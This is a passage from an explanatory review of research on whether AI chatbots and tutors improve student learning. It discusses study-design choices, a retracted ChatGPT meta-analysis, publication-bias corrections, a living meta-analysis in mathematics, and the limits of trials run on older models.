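The ALEKS study avoids the Chinese study's main weaknesses because it doesn't depend on recalled starting dates or on a shrinking group of non-users. A student who lost interest in school, or whose parents moved away, would probably spend less time on graph problems too, so neither change is likely to explain the fall in time spent. The comparison of supervised and unsupervised tests also makes a general loss of effort an unlikely explanation.

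The Chinese study is better at ruling out changes that affected everyone, such as the pandemic or a new curriculum, because exam scores stayed level over the same months among pupils at the same schools who never used AI. Strömberg and colleagues could also follow individual pupils from their homework to their exams. Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't, because their study times and test results came from different groups of students.

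## How do study design and publication bias change the answer?

In the Chinese county, pupils' exam scores fell by about a fifth after they started using AI. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons with Gemini raised scores by 0.26 SD. Both results may be right, because the pupils used AI in different ways and the researchers measured different things. Some design choices can turn a gain into a loss even when the AI stays the same.

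### Choices that can reverse a result

The most obvious design choice is whether students can use the AI during the test. In the Turkish high-school trial, a chatbot with almost no safeguards raised marks by 48% while students had it, but lowered them by 17% in the exam they took without it.

The comparison group can matter as much. In Spain, students with timed access to a chatbot scored higher than those with unrestricted access, but no higher than those with no chatbot. When UK pupils retried a question, those helped by LearnLM did far better than those given written hints and about as well as those helped by human tutors.

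Study time also makes a difference. Brazilian students with ChatGPT studied for much less time than those without it, and weeks later they knew less. At Middlebury, students with ChatGPT studied for as long as those without it and learned slightly more. Results also depend on the type of test. Eedi's AI tutors raised scores on similar follow-up questions by about 14 percentage points but produced no clear gain on a broad standardised test.

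Some effects build up slowly. The loss on monthly exams in the Chinese county took about six months to reach its full size, so a six-week trial would have found a smaller loss. A trial with scheduled AI lessons, as in Sierra Leone, also measures something different from one in which pupils can ignore the tutor, as they usually did with Khanmigo in Tennessee.

Researchers can defend any of these choices. A head teacher considering opening the computer room after school wants to know how an hour with a tutor compares with no extra hour, while a developer may want to know whether the chat adds anything to a good worksheet. Averaging the two answers is a problem because they address different questions.

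### A retracted average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. Most meta-analyses on AI and learning report this average as Hedges' g, the effect in standard deviations with a small correction for studies with few participants.

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published the most widely shared meta-analysis on ChatGPT and learning in May 2025, in a Springer Nature journal. From 51 studies, they concluded that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to about the 81st percentile. They also reported a gain of 0.457 SD in higher-order thinking, and suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in education. Readers had opened the paper 492,000 times before the journal retracted it on 22 April 2026, according to GovTech's *Science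 Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

The retraction notice is short. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) quotes the editor's "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis", which undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The notice adds that the authors hadn't responded to the journal's messages about the retraction. It doesn't list the discrepancies, but critics had already found plenty:

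- Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic reported numerous errors in the data that Wang and Fan had taken from the studies, in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*. They also found that the paper's own chart of results implied an average of about 0.5, not 0.867, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).
- The 51 papers included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a paper with no comparison between a ChatGPT group and a control group, and another meta-analysis, as Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, discovered when they checked them. In eight of the 36 comparisons that tested learning directly, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT in the final test.
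- In 33 of the studies, fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT, as the researcher Ilkka Tuomi pointed out.

Six days after the paper appeared, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) had reanalysed its data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. They found that correcting for publication bias greatly reduced the effects and removed the evidence of a benefit. These 51 studies therefore can't establish that ChatGPT has a benefit, though it may still have one.

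### What does a causal claim need?

Wang and Fan's paper was not the only one with weak foundations. Deng and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis, which put the overall effect of ChatGPT at 0.70 SD, drew on many of the same studies. In a commentary on it, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, set out three conditions that a study should meet, at a minimum, before anyone claims that ChatGPT caused a gain:

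1. **The researchers describe the treatment precisely.** "Students used ChatGPT" could mean that it corrected their grammar or that it tutored them for a term.
2. **The control condition is meaningful.** Readers need to know what the other students did, and it has to be a sensible alternative.
3. **The outcome is a valid measure of learning.** Work that students did with ChatGPT's help doesn't qualify.

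The second condition reflects Richard Clark's 1983 argument that learning gains come from the teaching methods used with a medium such as television or a computer, not from the medium itself. If students with ChatGPT get feedback on their essays and the control group gets none, the feedback could explain the whole gain.

Lawson and colleagues checked whether the studies behind Deng's average gave both groups the same general teaching methods, the same practice for the test and the same study time. In 27 comparisons, students with ChatGPT did significantly better on a real test of learning. Only one of these clearly matched the groups on all three features. Eleven clearly didn't, and for the other 15, the papers left out too much information to tell.

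Those numbers are evidence of poor reporting more than of wrong results. Of the 63 comparisons, only six clearly met the standard, but 43 would meet it if the missing details turned out to be harmless. The standard is also stricter than a school may need. A school with nobody to comment on drafts can reasonably count the feedback as part of what ChatGPT provides. Lawson and colleagues accept such conclusions about a whole package, as long as nobody credits the technology alone. Weidlich and colleagues think averages from this literature could be too low as well as too high.

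### From 0.6 to 0.2

Publication bias distorts results most when studies are small. Suppose an AI tutor really raises scores by 0.2 SD, and many teams test it with 30 students in each group. By chance, some will find a large gain and others a loss. A gain has to reach about 0.52 SD to be statistically significant in these studies, so if journals publish only significant gains, every published result will be at least two and a half times the true gain. With 500 students in each group, the threshold is only about 0.12 SD, and most teams would get a publishable result close to the true gain.

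Statisticians can partly correct for publication bias. If small studies report much larger effects than big ones, or if results just short of significance are suspiciously rare, some studies are probably missing, and statisticians can use a model to estimate what the average effect would have been with them. This can overcorrect, because small studies sometimes have larger effects for reasons other than missing studies. In Kulik and Fletcher's review of older tutoring software, for example, small evaluations more often used tests written to fit the program.

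František Bartoš also led the largest attempt to apply such corrections to AI and learning, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026). It pooled 1,840 results from 67 earlier meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for this bias cut the average effect from roughly 0.6 SD to 0.196 SD. With the corrected effect, an average student would move to the 58th percentile instead of the 73rd. The 95% credible interval for the corrected average runs from 0.000 to 0.323, so the true average could be zero.

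They also report a prediction interval, from −1.521 to 1.908, where the effect in one new study would probably fall. The credible interval shows how uncertain the average is. The prediction interval is much wider because effects differ so much from study to study, and collecting more studies wouldn't remove those differences. An effect at the bottom of the range would move an average student down to about the 6th percentile, and one at the top would move her up to the 97th. If effects are spread evenly around the average, roughly four in ten would be negative.

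This makes the average almost useless to a school buying a tutor. The school needs to know whether one product will help its own pupils, and it can infer very little about that from the fact that the product uses AI. Bartoš and colleagues looked for features that reliably went with a benefit and found none, so the school can't narrow the range of likely effects much by reading the literature as a whole. It needs a trial of that tutor, or a very similar one, in similar lessons.

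This doesn't mean the school faces a 40% risk of harm, though. The pooled studies cover very different tools, students and tests, and mistakes in the original studies widen the range further. None of the randomised trials described above found an effect on test scores near either end of that range.

*A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* combined 12 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.74 SD, but that average will be biased if all 12 draw on the same biased literature. Patrick O'Neill audited a set of meta-analyses and concluded that none gave a valid basis for its claims, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

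### Why do the mathematics studies look better?

A more careful synthesis, *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), has reached a more favourable result. It is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, updated every two months after a new search for studies. Its average effect was 0.31 SD in January 2026, rose to 0.57 by September, and fell to 0.52 in November. It has found no sign of publication bias.

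| | Bartoš and colleagues | Strohmaier and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI and learning in general, before and after 2023 | Generative AI in mathematics |
| Evidence | 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses | 74 results from 37 studies |
| Average before correction | About 0.6 SD | 0.52 SD |
| Average after correction | 0.196 SD (0.000 to 0.323) | 0.50 SD (0.00 to 0.72) |

The two averages are similar before correcting for publication bias, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to correct. One reason may be that Strohmaier and colleagues were stricter about which studies to include. They read every study themselves, asked authors to explain implausible data, and left out studies whose authors didn't reply. In November they dropped a study that had used another team's data without acknowledgement. Such screening could remove some of the small studies with improbably large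 effects that make a literature look biased.

Another reason is that 37 studies are too few for a good test. Strohmaier and colleagues call their evidence against publication bias only "anecdotal" and estimate a 27% probability that there is some. Their corrected interval reaches zero and overlaps with that of Bartoš and colleagues. Mathematics education may have less publication bias than other fields, but nobody has shown this yet. Boolzen and colleagues, who reviewed science, technology and mathematics together, found an average effect of only 0.076 SD after correction, though just four of their studies were about mathematics.

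Even without publication bias, 0.52 may be higher than a school should expect. Where they can, Strohmaier and colleagues divide the difference in pupils' progress by the spread of scores before the lessons. That spread is often narrow because pupils don't know much yet. Suppose a class starts a unit on vectors with an SD of 2 points and finishes with an SD of 5. If the AI group gains 2 points more than the others, the effect is 1 SD using the starting spread and 0.4 SD using the final spread. Also, 17 of the 37 studies didn't assign anyone at random. The 12 that randomised individual students averaged 0.35 SD, although the differences between designs could be due to chance.

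The effect averaged 0.68 SD in studies where both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but 0.09 SD in the four studies where AI replaced the teacher. This difference could mean that AI works best as an addition to teaching, or only that students with a teacher and AI got more help than students with just a teacher. Longer programmes also had larger effects. The effect was about 0.39 SD for one hour in total and rose by another 0.14 SD each time the hours doubled. Strohmaier and colleagues examined these features one at a time, so they can't tell which mattered.

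Results still vary widely between studies. By a rough calculation from their figures, the effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.3 and 1.4 SD. This range is more favorable than the one from Bartoš and colleagues, but it still includes negative effects.

The rise since January doesn't show that AI tutors are getting better, either. Strohmaier and colleagues' second version, published in March, found an average of 0.42 across only 21 studies, six of them new. With so few studies, a handful of additions can change the average a lot.

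### Reviewing fewer studies more carefully

Researchers can also describe the best studies one by one instead of calculating a single average, as Walker and colleagues did in their Stanford review. Of its 52 papers, 20 came from the previous edition in March 2026.

To find the rest, they started with 868 papers that their research database had added for October 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rated 185 of them on eight points, such as whether the groups were alike at the start, and rejected any paper with the lowest rating on even one point. It passed 81. The researchers added the 16 papers that the model hadn't rated, read all 97 and accepted 32. The model may have rejected some good studies. The database consists mainly of preprints, so the review may also have missed work that appeared only in journals. But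 relying on preprints probably reduces publication bias, because researchers can post them without persuading journal editors that a null result is interesting.

The review's main conclusion is that AI seems more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, though neither use has consistent effects. Students often enjoy working with AI more without learning more. The evidence doesn't yet show which design features matter most.

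Twelve of the papers tested tools for teachers and tutors, with equally mixed results. In one Turkish trial, 193 teachers either got a GPT-4o assistant for a semester or taught as usual. The teachers with the assistant mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among students of weaker teachers. In a US trial with 900 human tutors, some got AI suggestions during their mathematics sessions, and their pupils mastered more of the lesson topics than the other tutors' pupils did. Pupils of less experienced tutors benefited most.

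Only five of the 42 papers on tools for students come from US schools, and most of the new studies took place in higher education. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI widens inequality, and no evidence of lasting gains.

Their description of the evidence as "mixed" could also be misleading, because several of the trials that found no significant difference had only 20 to 50 participants. A trial with 20 people in two equal groups would miss even an effect of 1 SD more than 40% of the time, so its failure to find a difference doesn't contradict a larger trial that found a gain of 0.2 SD. The screening also focused on whether a study's design could support a causal claim, so a study could pass despite other weaknesses. The *Your Brain on ChatGPT* experiment passed with only 18 people in each group.

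### Trials of older models

A good trial can take a year or more to run and publish, and the models change faster than that. The English experiment with history texts came out in 2026 but used GPT-3.5. The trials in Turkish and Harvard classrooms used GPT-4, and those at Middlebury and in Taiwan used GPT-4o. Only a few trials used GPT-5, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger than any of these.

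Results that depended on the AI's mistakes are probably out of date. GPT-4 solved only about half of the practice problems in the Turkish study, and the Harvard researchers had to give it every solution in advance. A tutor built on a current model would make far fewer errors and need less preparation, so the older trials may understate how well an AI can now teach a student who wants to learn.

Results that depended on what students did are likely to hold up longer as models improve, because more accurate answers don't make copying less tempting. Most Tennessee pupils rarely asked Khanmigo for an explanation, so poor explanations weren't the reason they ignored it. People who used GPT-5 still did worse on fractions once they lost access to it.

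There is little direct evidence on whether stronger models produce more learning. Strohmaier and colleagues sorted their studies by the age of the technology and found an average effect of 0.42 SD for models from 2022 and 0.74 SD for models from 2025. Both estimates are so uncertain that there may be no real difference, and only one study used technology from 2026. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023, which suggests that the arrival of language models didn't change the average result much. Their data can't show how the latest models affect learning.

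Old and new studies are also hard to compare because their comparison groups differ. Students in a 2022 comparison group had no AI, but by 2025 students in such a group could use ChatGPT on their phones, as some of those waiting for the Carnegie Mellon tutor may have done. A better tutor could therefore show a smaller advantage in a newer trial. To measure the effect of the model alone, researchers would have to run the same tutor with an older model for some students and a newer one for others, and none of the 52 papers in the Stanford review did that.
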